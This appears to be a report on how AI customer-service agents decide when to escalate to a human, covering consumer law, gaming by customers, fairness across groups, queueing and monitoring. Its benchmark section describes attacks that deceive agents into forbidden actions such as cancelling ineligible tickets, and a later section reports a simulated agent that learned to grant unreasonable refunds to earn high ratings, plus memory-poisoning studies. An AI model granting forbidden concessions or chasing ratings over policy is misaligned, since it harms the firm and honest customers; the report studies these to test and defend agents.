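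In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance gives consumers a narrower right. Since June 2026, they have been able to ask for human intervention when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract before they sign it. The European Commission has also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which could extend access to a human to other sectors. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make firms disclose their use of AI and transfer customers on request to a person based in the country.

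### Managing the queue when a plain request works

If customers can reach a human just by asking, they don't have to pretend. But the firm can no longer use the trigger to keep the queue short, and even a small increase in requests can lengthen it considerably. In the simplest model of a queue, with one worker and requests that arrive at random, the average time from request to resolution is the average length of a conversation divided by the share of time the worker is free. If conversations average six minutes, that time is 30 minutes when the worker is busy 80% of the time and 60 minutes at 90%, so an eighth more requests doubles it. The same happens to large teams, but only closer to full capacity.

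If the firm let long waits discourage people, it would restore the obstacle the laws are meant to remove. Spain's three-minute target and New York's requirement for timely help both restrict this. Callbacks are a better option because they move requests to quieter hours and customers don't have to stay on the line. The agent can also keep working on the problem while the customer waits, so some customers get their answer and leave the queue.

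If staff take angry or urgent-sounding customers first, people who no longer need to fake anger to reach a human will fake it to reach one sooner. The firm can avoid this by serving people in order of arrival and, unless someone may be in danger, briefly checking claims of an emergency before moving anyone ahead.

Users shouldn't get a better offer than the agent would make just because they ask for a human or get angry, but staff still need discretion over unusual cases.

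A right to speak to a human does not stop customers from avoiding one. Someone making a false $49 claim will not use that right, so the firm needs its refund limits and checks as much as before.

### Whether gaming is legitimate

People disagree about whether customers who game triggers do anything wrong. One view is that gaming is abuse that harms other customers. Someone who fakes a problem takes up staff time while people with real problems wait. Firms recover the cost of false refunds through higher prices, or pass it on to small sellers, as China's marketplaces did. Gaming also leads firms to tighten their triggers, which hurts people who need help and don't know how to exaggerate.

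The other view is that customers are responding reasonably to firms that hide their staff. A firm that ignores a polite request but responds to a threat to leave teaches its customers to make threats. Samuel Levine, New York's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, told reporters that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds" and avoid fixing mistakes. According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city cited the advocacy group's research with Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy when it moved to ban "doom loops", in which irrelevant menus and unhelpful answers leave customers stuck.

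The second view is convincing for a customer who has plainly asked for a person and not reached one, as happened to Caswell with four of the ten agents she tested. A false threat to leave does little harm, and the firm gave the customer no honest way to reach its staff. The view is less convincing for someone who invents an emergency, because he moves ahead of people with real emergencies, who aren't to blame for the firm hiding its staff. It doesn't excuse a false refund claim, because a firm doesn't owe anyone money just for being hard to reach.

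A firm that hides its escalation triggers has a weaker complaint about gaming, because hidden triggers favour customers who look up the tricks over those who explain their problem. Publishing an honest way to reach a human gives both groups the same information. Once that route works within a reasonable time, a customer who fakes distress to get help sooner can no longer blame the firm for concealing how to reach its staff.

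## Measuring who bears the cost

In the 0-to-10 example so far, everyone willing to exaggerate found it equally hard. Real users differ in language, free time and knowledge of what works, so a threshold that suits most of them can shut out the people who find exaggeration hardest.

### When exaggeration is harder for some people

Suppose half of users are fluent in the agent's language and half are still learning it. Needs in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone gains 6 by reaching a human. Fluent users still lose 2 for each point of exaggeration, but learners lose 4 because finding the right words takes them longer. Fluent users will therefore exaggerate by up to 3 points, and learners by at most 1.5.

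With a threshold of 10, every fluent user with a need of 7 or more still reaches a human. Learners reach one only if their need is at least 8.5, so the firm misses half of the learners who need a human.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced social burden to measure this kind of harm. It is the lowest manipulation cost that would get a deserving person the right decision, averaged over all deserving people, including those who give up. At a threshold of 10, the burden is 3 for fluent users and 6 for learners.

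They also prove that the gap follows a simple formula. If one group pays *κ* times as much to manipulate, and its deserving members are otherwise the same as the other group's, then

gap in burden = (*κ* − 1) × burden of the group that pays less

Raising the threshold never lowers the burden on the less burdened group, so it never narrows the gap. Here *κ* is 2 and the gap is 3.

At a threshold of 7, nobody who needs a human has to exaggerate to get one, so the burden is zero and the firm misses nobody in either group. Some inequality remains, because 30% of fluent users but only 15% of learners get a human they don't need.

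A gap can also arise when exaggeration is equally hard for everyone, if deserving members of one group look less deserving to begin with. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but only unfamiliarity with the language in someone else. They found a similar pattern in 301,536 real American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They then modeled the effect of raising the lending threshold, using assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score. If each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, a higher threshold widens the gap in burden, and the gap widens faster if points are harder for Black borrowers to gain.

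They conclude that designers should often settle for less than the most accurate threshold. For example, an aid organisation after a disaster has too little aid to ignore gaming, but the people who need its help are the least able to make extra effort. A designer who is unsure how quickly users will learn a rule can also start with a low threshold and raise it gradually.

### One threshold for two groups

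The firm could avoid all errors in the example by using a threshold of 10 for fluent users and 8.5 for learners. But firms can seldom apply different rules to different groups, especially when the law protects the characteristic that separates them. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when everyone faces the same rule, a designer who minimises the harm from errors wrongly accepts some members of the group that can manipulate more easily, wrongly refuses some members of the other group, or does both, but makes no other errors.

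In the example, she chooses between 8.5 and 10. At 8.5, the firm needlessly escalates 15% of fluent users' cases and misses no learners, if they all exaggerate as much as they need to. At 10, it escalates nobody needlessly but misses 15% of learners' cases, which is half of those that need a human.

Which threshold does less harm depends on the size of the groups. If a missed escalation is *w* times as bad as a needless one, the lower threshold is better only when learners make up more than 1/(1 + *w*) of users, which is 25% when *w* = 3. If learners are only 20% of users, a threshold of 8.5 does 12 units of harm per 100 cases and a threshold of 10 does 9. The designer would choose 10, and her overall figures would look good because the firm would miss only 3% of all cases. But it would miss half of the learners who need help, which only separate figures for learners would show.

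### When help for one group backfires

A possible remedy is to make the trigger easier to meet for the group that struggles with it, for example by offering learners help with writing. Hu and colleagues call this a subsidy, and find cases in which it benefits only the designer and leaves both groups worse off.

In the 0-to-10 example, suppose the groups are equal in size and a missed escalation is three times as bad as a needless one, so the designer has chosen a threshold of 8.5. Writing help then reduces learners' loss per point of exaggeration from 4 to 3, so they can exaggerate by up to 2 points. The designer can now raise the threshold to 9 without missing any learners who need escalation, which cuts needless escalations of fluent users from 15% to 10%.

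The higher threshold harms learners more than the writing help benefits them. A learner with a need of 8 used to lose 2 by exaggerating half a point, and now loses 3 by exaggerating a whole point. The average burden rises from 1.5 to 2 for learners and from 0.75 to 1.33 for fluent users. No user in either group gains. Keeping the threshold at 8.5 would have reduced the burden on learners to about 1.1, but would have allowed some needless escalations. A firm that introduces writing help should therefore not raise the threshold just because messages become clearer.

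Helping users improve their case is safer than helping them present it. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models subsidies that lower the cost of genuine improvement but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, the costs to both groups approach zero, and so does the gap between them. In customer service, the agent could look up the order number or receipt itself instead of asking the customer for it.

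Some people also find manipulation easier because they know somebody who has succeeded. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models users who copy similar people whom the classifier has accepted. In its simulations, copying turned refusals into acceptances more often than manipulating alone. Classifiers designed on the assumption that everyone acts alone typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when people copied each other. In this model, a user who sees no accepted peers does not manipulate at all, so an isolated customer is at a disadvantage even if she writes as well as anyone else. The simulations do not measure how often real customers copy each other, but the surveys of people who look up ways round chatbots suggest that many do.

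### Anger detectors and dialect

An anger trigger can treat groups unequally even if nobody games it, because the detector may mistake one group's ordinary language for anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tweets from Los Angeles. Some used many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and the others used few or none. Only African American annotators fluent in the dialect judged the tweets that used it heavily.

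SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly labeled 25% of the tweets with little or no dialect as angry, and 60% of those with a lot. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes overall, but it still found false anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect and missed joy four times as often. Extra training on more diverse writing only lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratio for false anger to 2.6. The detectors gave swearing more weight than annotators fluent in the dialect did, although its speakers often swear only for emphasis.

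The study used 875 labelled tweets from 2010 to 2014, and only three of the annotators spoke the dialect. Complaints to a shop also differ from tweets, so the bias in complaints is more likely to have the same direction than the same size.

If SpanEmo's error rates held in customer service, an anger trigger would transfer 600 of every 1,000 calm customers who write in the dialect, compared with 250 of every 1,000 other calm customers. The dialect writers would reach a human without pretending to be angry, but staff would receive them as angry customers, and workers on Taobao made less effort after emotional escalations than after technical ones. A dialect writer who would rather stay with the agent has to change how she normally writes. The bias does more harm if the firm also uses the anger label to end abusive conversations or to judge whether a claim is suspicious.

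Detectors can also miss anger. A polite greeting misled the model on Taobao, so a trigger may overlook angry customers from cultures where people are expected to begin complaints politely. Dorn and colleagues did not test second-language writers, who may sound blunter or milder than they intend. A firm with many such customers can't assume its detector classifies their messages correctly.

### Writing style and inconsistent decisions

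Agents that decide cases from written accounts can also respond to the writer's style. Priest's experiment provides the most detailed figures. It used complaints in 36 styles and found that style mattered far less than facts, but it tested remedies, not escalation.

Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer received slightly more generous remedies. In 1,000 complaints that Priest held out for the final test, the largest difference in the chance of receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between the more and less educated styles with GPT-4o-mini. That model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so complaints in the less educated styles were about 5% less likely to receive it.

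Inconsistency was a bigger problem than bias towards a group. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 14.6% of complaints when they were written in at least one style but not in all. The rewriting sometimes altered a fact, but this explained little of the disagreement. When Priest removed the versions that other models had flagged for altered facts, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 94% as often as before.

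Inconsistent decisions favour persistent users. A customer who rewords a refused claim and sends it again may find a wording that works, while one who accepts the first answer gets nothing. The firm can reduce this advantage by changing its decision only when the customer adds a new fact.

Rewriting every complaint into one plain style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. In Jev, however, it reversed two gaps, for age and education, leaving them nearly as large in the other direction. The rewriting also made complaints less emotional, which could hide signs of a customer's distress. A distress trigger should therefore run on the original message, and any human who takes over the case should read that message too.

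Priest did not test messages written in a dialect, and standardisation may be riskier for people who write in one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six language models it tested favoured standard English when continuing a text, even when the user was writing in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly. In African American English, "be" can mark a habit, so a model that changed it to "is" could make a delivery that always comes late sound like one that came late once.

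### How needless escalations lengthen the queue

A lenient threshold removes the need to exaggerate, but people who need a human may wait longer. Suppose ten customers an hour contact the agent in the 0-to-10 example, half of them fluent and half learners. One worker handles the escalated cases, which take her ten minutes on average. If everyone told the truth, a threshold of 7 would send her three cases an hour. The queueing formula used earlier for plain requests gives an average of 20 minutes from escalation to resolution.

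If everyone games the trigger, the person handling escalations gets 5.25 cases an hour and the average wait rises to 80 minutes. Fluent users cause two-thirds of the needless escalations, but everyone waits equally long. A wait that long would put off some customers, whether or not they need a human, so the actual average would probably be lower.

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) gives a condition for staff to keep up. For each type of case, the firm divides the number the agent leaves unresolved per hour by the number staff could finish per hour if they did nothing else. The results must not add up to more than 1. In the example, the total is 5.25/6, or 0.875. If language models made exaggeration as easy for learners as it is for fluent users, the total would reach 1. The worker would then have no spare time to recover from busy spells, and the queue would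 keep growing. The burden would fall equally on the two groups, but people who need a human would be worse off in both.

The condition also shows that some needless escalations do more harm than others. A pretender whose dispute takes an hour uses as much of the worker's time as six pretenders whose questions take ten minutes each.

A firm could respond to a long queue by escalating less. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how far it should go when the trigger is the agent's confidence. Their rule is the earlier one for confidence, with the cost of delaying other cases added to the cost of a review:

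escalate if confidence < 1 − (cost of review + cost of added delay) / cost of an error

In the experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per time step. The reviewer has a 35% chance of finishing a case in each step. Without the cost of delay, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. When that cost is included, the formula gives a threshold of 69% if no cases are waiting and the firm is about to stop taking new ones, and the best threshold is never higher than that. If five cases are already waiting at that point, the threshold falls to 27%.

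Needless escalations can therefore cause the agent to miss necessary ones. When pretenders fill the queue, the threshold falls and the agent starts to decide doubtful cases that a human would have handled on a quiet day. Customers with false claims benefit too, because the agent pays claims it would otherwise have sent for review. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions, where no users were trying to game it. A firm that adopts the rule can protect important cases by setting a separate error penalty for each type of case. If the penalty is 10 instead of 1, the threshold with five cases waiting is still 93%.

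Automation can also free staff time. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, find in numerical examples that adding a chatbot can improve service quality, because the firm may keep its staff and let them work longer on each remaining request. Needless escalations use up that extra time.

### What to report for each group

Overall averages hide most of these differences, so a designer should report needless escalations, missed escalations, burden and waiting time separately for each group. The table shows these measures by group for the example with ten customers an hour.

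| Threshold | Group | Needless escalations | Missed escalations | Average burden | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Fluent users | 30% | 0% | 0 | 80 minutes |
| 7 | Learners | 15% | 0% | 0 | 80 minutes |
| 8.5 | Fluent users | 15% | 0% | 0.75 | 27 minutes |
| 8.5 | Learners | 0% | 0% | 1.5 | 27 minutes |
| 10 | Fluent users | 0% | 0% | 3 | 16 minutes |
| 10 | Learners | 0% | 15% | 6 | 16 minutes |

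*Escalations are shares of all cases in the group. Everyone games the trigger when it benefits them. Times cover only cases that reach the worker.*

The threshold of 8.5 looks like a good compromise here only because learners exaggerate by exactly the right amount. If they were all truthful, it would miss half of those who need a human, just as a threshold of 10 does when they exaggerate.

Equal escalation rates don't prove that a trigger is fair. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that a classifier can accept the same share of each group and still impose a higher manipulation burden on one of them. Suppose reaching a human is worth 12 to learners instead of 6, perhaps because they have nobody else to ask. They would then exaggerate by up to 3 points, as fluent users do, and a threshold of 10 would escalate exactly the right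 30% of each group. The burden on learners would still be 6, twice that on fluent users.

A firm can estimate burden by recording how many messages, attempts and minutes people in each group need to reach a human when their case requires one. These records should include people who gave up, because otherwise the firm will underestimate the burden on the groups that the trigger discourages most.

Waiting times can mislead in the same way. In the table, the queue is shortest at a threshold of 10 partly because half of the learners who need a human never join it.

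## Testing a design before release and monitoring it afterwards

The calculations so far depend on numbers that a designer can only guess before release, such as how many users will game a trigger and how far they will go. A test with simulated users can show how much harm each kind of gaming would do, but the firm has to monitor the trigger after release to find out how common each kind is.

### Testing with pairs of cases

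The designer first lists the facts that should bring in a human, leaving out the signals the trigger will detect. "Escalate customers who have lost money to fraud" is a usable rule, but "Escalate angry customers" isn't, because it doesn't specify what the anger is supposed to indicate.

Before simulating any gaming, the designer should check that the agent can follow the rule. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested a rule that an agent must escalate when a customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. A message that adds a new question or detail doesn't count. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model given the rule in plain language, judged correctly in only 56% of dialogues whether an agent had followed it. Mazza and Levi then split the rule into simple questions for the model and used ordinary code to combine the answers, which raised its accuracy to 82%.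 With the same questions, another inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, improved from 72% to 91%. Adding training cases designed to expose mistakes helped on three other tasks but made no difference on escalation.

Next, the designer builds pairs of cases with the same facts but different signals. If a customer reports a duplicate charge calmly in one version and furiously in the other, the trigger should treat both alike. She also needs pairs with the same signals but different facts, such as two equally calm customers, one of whom has lost his savings to a scam. Without these pairs, a trigger that never escalates anyone would pass the test.

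A language model can then play the users. Some tell the truth, some try to reach a human when they don't need one, and some try to keep a human from seeing a doubtful claim. Each simulated user gets a goal, the facts of the case and several attempts, and can change approach after each reply. The simulated users should see the escalation rule only if the firm plans to publish it.

The table shows hypothetical results for two designs, one based on the customer's tone and the other on the firm's records.

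| Users | Error | Tone trigger | Records trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Needless escalations | 8 | 14 |
| Truthful | Missed escalations | 10 | 12 |
| Seeking a human | Needless escalations | 61 | 22 |
| Avoiding a human | Missed escalations | 35 | 15 |

*Invented numbers. Needless escalations are out of 100 cases that don't need a human, and missed escalations are out of 100 that do.*

The tone trigger makes fewer errors with truthful users, so it would do better in a test without gaming. But seekers raise its needless escalations by 53, compared with 8 for the records trigger, and avoiders raise its missed escalations by 25, compared with 3. If 10% of real cases need a human, and users who need one are as likely to game the trigger as users who don't, the records trigger makes fewer errors once more than about 13% of users game it. That threshold hardly changes if a missed escalation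 is three times as bad as a needless one.

With 100 cases in each row, the gap between 8 and 14 could be due to chance, but the gap between 61 and 22 could not. The designer also has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ in how readily they escalate.

### Three benchmarks of customers who want too much

Several research groups have tested how well customer service agents keep to a policy when customers want more than it allows. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing set of simulated service tasks into τ-break, which contains 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes a specific forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation. The paper's attack system, CRAFT, uses several language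 models to study the policy, plan a deception and talk to the agent.

When GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, customers who simply asked for the forbidden action got it in 42.5% of airline attempts, and CRAFT got it in 70%. In 85% of cases, CRAFT succeeded at least once in four attempts. Across five models in the agent's role, CRAFT's success rate per attempt ranged from 53.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 80% for Qwen2.5. In retail, where the agent only had to verify the customer's identity first, CRAFT's rate ranged from 2.5% to 31.7%. All the models tested are now old.

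Removing the component that picks out the relevant parts of the policy cut CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o from 70% to 55%. Knowing the policy therefore helps an attacker, but hiding it would not have made this agent safe, because more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that change only the agent's instructions. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's wishes helped little. Repeating the whole policy throughout the conversation helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts helped most. Even so, CRAFT succeeded in more than 80% of cases, averaged across the models, when it had four attempts.

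*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covers more kinds of service but in less depth. Its benchmark has 100 scripts across 10 service domains, and two language models score only the agent's first reply. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, 28% at a hotel front desk and between 2% and 6% in the safest domains, which included healthcare and second-hand sales. Adjusted for differences between domains and judges, the success rates were 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. The most effective technique was payload splitting, which divides an instruction into parts that look harmless and succeeded 26.2% of the time.

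Zhang tested no defences. The agents had no tools, so a success means the agent agreed to a concession but could not carry it out. A firm whose software blocks unauthorised refunds would lose less money than these rates suggest, though it would still have to deal with customers its agent had promised refunds.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a paired test. It matches each of 17 dishonest requests to a retailer with at least one honest request. For example, an honest customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account, while a dishonest customer asks for the money to be sent somewhere the shop hasn't approved. Variations bring the total to 2,852 tasks. The simulated customer doesn't know the policy, adapts to the agent's replies and, in many cases, ends up asking for something the policy allows. The agent fails if it takes a forbidden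 action or doesn't reach the correct final result.

Failure rates for six models ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. The average rose from 39% to 56% if the customer first made an unrelated honest request in the same conversation. Resending the policy to the agent before the attack didn't help the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A commanding tone raised Mistral Large 3's failure rate by 6.5 percentage points when the facts were the same, but the effect of tone differed between models.

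Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two defences that can block an agent's actions. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the shop's records, while Policy-Guard uses a second language model to compare the action with the policy and the conversation. In the table's combined score, the agent earns credit for explicitly refusing a dishonest request, scaled by the share of matched honest requests it completes.

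| Average of six models | Failure rate under attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard did slightly better against the attacks alone, but its combined score was lower. Both defences increased refusals of dishonest requests by similar amounts, so the lower score means that agents using Policy-Guard completed fewer honest requests. A firm that measured only resistance to attacks would choose the defence that serves honest customers worse.

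These benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent grants requests it shouldn't. That error resembles a missed escalation if the firm wanted a human to see the case, but the agent should simply refuse many of these requests. None of the benchmarks has simulated customers try to reach a human they don't need, so they don't measure how often agents escalate needlessly. TACT-Bench lets the agent transfer customers, but a transfer without an explanation doesn't count as a refusal, and one that leaves an allowed request unfinished counts as a failure. A firm that adapts these tests therefore has to decide for each case whether the agent should grant the request, refuse it or escalate.

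Testers also have to check that the simulated customers act as instructed. In TACT-Bench, the model playing the customer sometimes refused to be dishonest, and the researchers discarded those conversations. Counting them as successful resistance would have made the agents look safer than they were.

### Monitoring escalations by reason

After release, the firm should record why the agent escalated each case and track the results for each reason separately. On Taobao, an overall average would have hidden the poorer results of emotional escalations. Ratings can mislead even when the firm separates them by reason. Chats that the agent finished alone got much lower ratings, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the low ratings reflect the agent's communication style rather than unsolved problems, because repeat contacts didn't clearly rise. A firm that treated low ratings as missed escalations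 would send its staff many cases that the agent had already settled.

A sudden change in how often a trigger fires may mean that users have discovered its rule. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 conversations a week and the anger trigger normally escalates 5% of them. Chance alone will rarely move that figure by more than 1.5 percentage points, so a jump to 8% needs an explanation. Somebody may have posted advice on what to type, or the firm may have shipped a faulty batch of products.

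Staff can distinguish these explanations by judging whether each escalated case needed a human. If 70 of the usual 100 cases a week needed one, and 75 of the 160 cases after the jump did, then 55 of the 60 extra escalations were needless, which suggests gaming. After a faulty batch, most of the extra cases would probably have needed a human. Staff should judge each case before seeing the agent's reason for escalating, which could influence them.

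Users who avoid escalation are harder to notice because they lower the escalation rate, which makes the agent look more capable. A cluster of claims just below a refund limit is one warning sign.

The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions separately for each level of risk and each version of the monitor. The same practice suits customer service, where agreement on $5 refunds needs to be measured separately from agreement on $500 refunds.

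### Estimating missed escalations from a random sample

A firm can't learn what the trigger missed by reviewing only escalated cases, so it sends humans a small random sample of all cases, whether or not the trigger fired. Routine records can leave out a lot. In a simulation of batch quality control in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (Chen and Cheng, 2026), the records contained results only for batches that had been retested, and 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and choice had no results.

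The necessary sample size depends on the expected miss rate, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *m*. For 95% confidence, the standard formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

To estimate a miss rate of 2% to within 1 percentage point, the firm needs to review 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 753, cases that the trigger would have left with the agent. If the trigger escalates 24% of all cases, the firm has to draw about 991 at random to get those 753. At $5 each, the 753 reviews cost about $3,800.

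The formula slightly understates the uncertainty, because a sample of 753 would contain only about 15 missed escalations. A more accurate method gives a range of 1.2% to 3.3%. Two monthly samples of this size would probably reveal a rise from 2% to 4%, but usually not a rise to 3%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A firm that wants equally precise figures for each group of customers needs a full sample from each.

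Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when the miss rate is low. If they wrongly label 1% of correctly closed cases as missed escalations, a true rate of 2% looks like almost 3%. A second reviewer can correct most of this error by checking only the roughly 22 cases the first one flagged. Both reviewers need the account records, because a false claim that fooled the agent may look ordinary in the conversation.

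An agent that misses 2% of the conversations it closes can be missing a much larger share of the people who need a human. Suppose it handles 100,000 conversations, escalates 24,000, half of which needed a human, and closes the other 76,000. If 2% of the closed conversations also needed a human, the agent has missed 1,520 people, about 11% of everyone who needed one.

If staff take over the sampled cases before the agent acts, they can also prevent some of the harm, and these random checks deter false claims.

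### How retraining can entrench gaming

A firm might retrain its trigger on recent cases as its users' behavior changes, but the old trigger has already influenced those cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's earlier predictions affect the data later used to train or validate it.

Suppose the firm labels every escalated case as one that needed a human and every closed case as one that didn't. These labels count customers who faked anger as needing a human and customers who hid false claims as honest. A trigger retrained on them learns to repeat both mistakes. Its measured accuracy may look excellent, because the firm is comparing it with the old trigger's decisions.

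*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the first conditions under which retraining is sure to overcome strategic behaviour. Under these conditions, retraining settles on a stable rule, one that fits the data the rule itself produces. Standard results of this kind require the model to have only a small influence on the data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also work when the influence is large, provided that the labels contain some information the model doesn't affect. In its simplest form, each round of retraining produces the prediction

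new prediction = *α* × stable signal + *β* × old prediction

For an escalation trigger, the stable signal could be the share of customers of a certain kind who really need a human. If the firm takes all its labels from the old trigger's decisions, *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, so the prediction never changes.

Suppose the trigger predicts that 80% of furious customers need a human, when only 20% do. If independent human judgements replace a tenth of the labels in each round, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.9. The prediction falls to 74% after one round and 68.6% after two, and it takes seven rounds to fall below 50%, which is halfway to the true rate.

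Hardt also shows how to avoid this wait. Dividing the second change (5.4 points) by the first (6 points) gives *β* = 0.9. The stable signal's part of the new prediction is therefore 74 − 0.9 × 80 = 2, and dividing this by 1 − *β* gives the true figure of 20%. The firm could get the same answer more simply by training only on its random sample, if the sample includes enough furious customers.

Both methods assume that the true share of furious-sounding customers who need a human stays the same. If word spreads that sounding angry gets customers through to a human, that share will fall, and the firm will have to measure it again.

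### Agents that learn the wrong lesson from refunds

Some agents store past cases and consult them later, so they can learn from gaming even if nobody retrains them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its actions and the ratings they earned. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable until round 60, then worsened sharply. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a single simulation with only ten test questions at each stage, but it shows how one customer's success could make an agent more generous to later customers.

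In another test, seven models received prepared memories in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. Without the memories, the models gave no harmful responses. With them, an average of 71.8% of responses were harmful, and telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback from biased users makes such errors worse. Its 108 question-and-answer cases cover seven fields, including customer service, and start with a mixture of sound and misleading memories. The simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers in 49% of cases in the first round and 78% in the third. Without the biased feedback, the third-round rate was 59%. Safety instructions reduced the rate from 78% to 65%, and tools for checking and correcting memories reduced it to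 46%.

A firm can apply the same idea before a memory causes harm. The agent should store a refund as a good example only after staff confirm that the customer was entitled to it, because a high rating shows only that the customer was pleased.

### Deciding when to change a rule

Learning from new outcomes helps most when the old estimates are wrong. In another simulation by Chen and Cheng, an agent could keep only one of two notes about refund eligibility. Learning from randomly assigned choices reduced the agent's losses by 38.5% when outdated estimates had led it to prefer the wrong notes, but increased them slightly when its estimates were already correct. Similarly, a firm that adjusts its trigger after every small change in the figures risks replacing a good rule because of random variation.

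Even if the evidence of gaming is clear, replacing a trigger is worthwhile only if the savings cover the expense before users learn to game the new one. The 55 extra needless escalations a week in the earlier example cost $275 at $5 each. If a replacement trigger costs $3,000 to build and test, the firm needs about 11 weeks to recover that. If users will work out the new trigger in eight weeks, the firm would do better to keep the old one and remove whatever users gain by setting it off, such as an earlier place in the queue.

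This calculation doesn't apply to missed escalations that put people in danger. One customer who reported a threat to her safety and never reached a human is reason enough to correct the trigger immediately, without waiting for another sample of 753.

For less urgent changes, the firm can run the paired test on both versions and then give the new one to a random half of customers. A trigger that escalates less often will almost always produce fewer needless escalations, so the firm also has to compare missed escalations in random samples from both halves.
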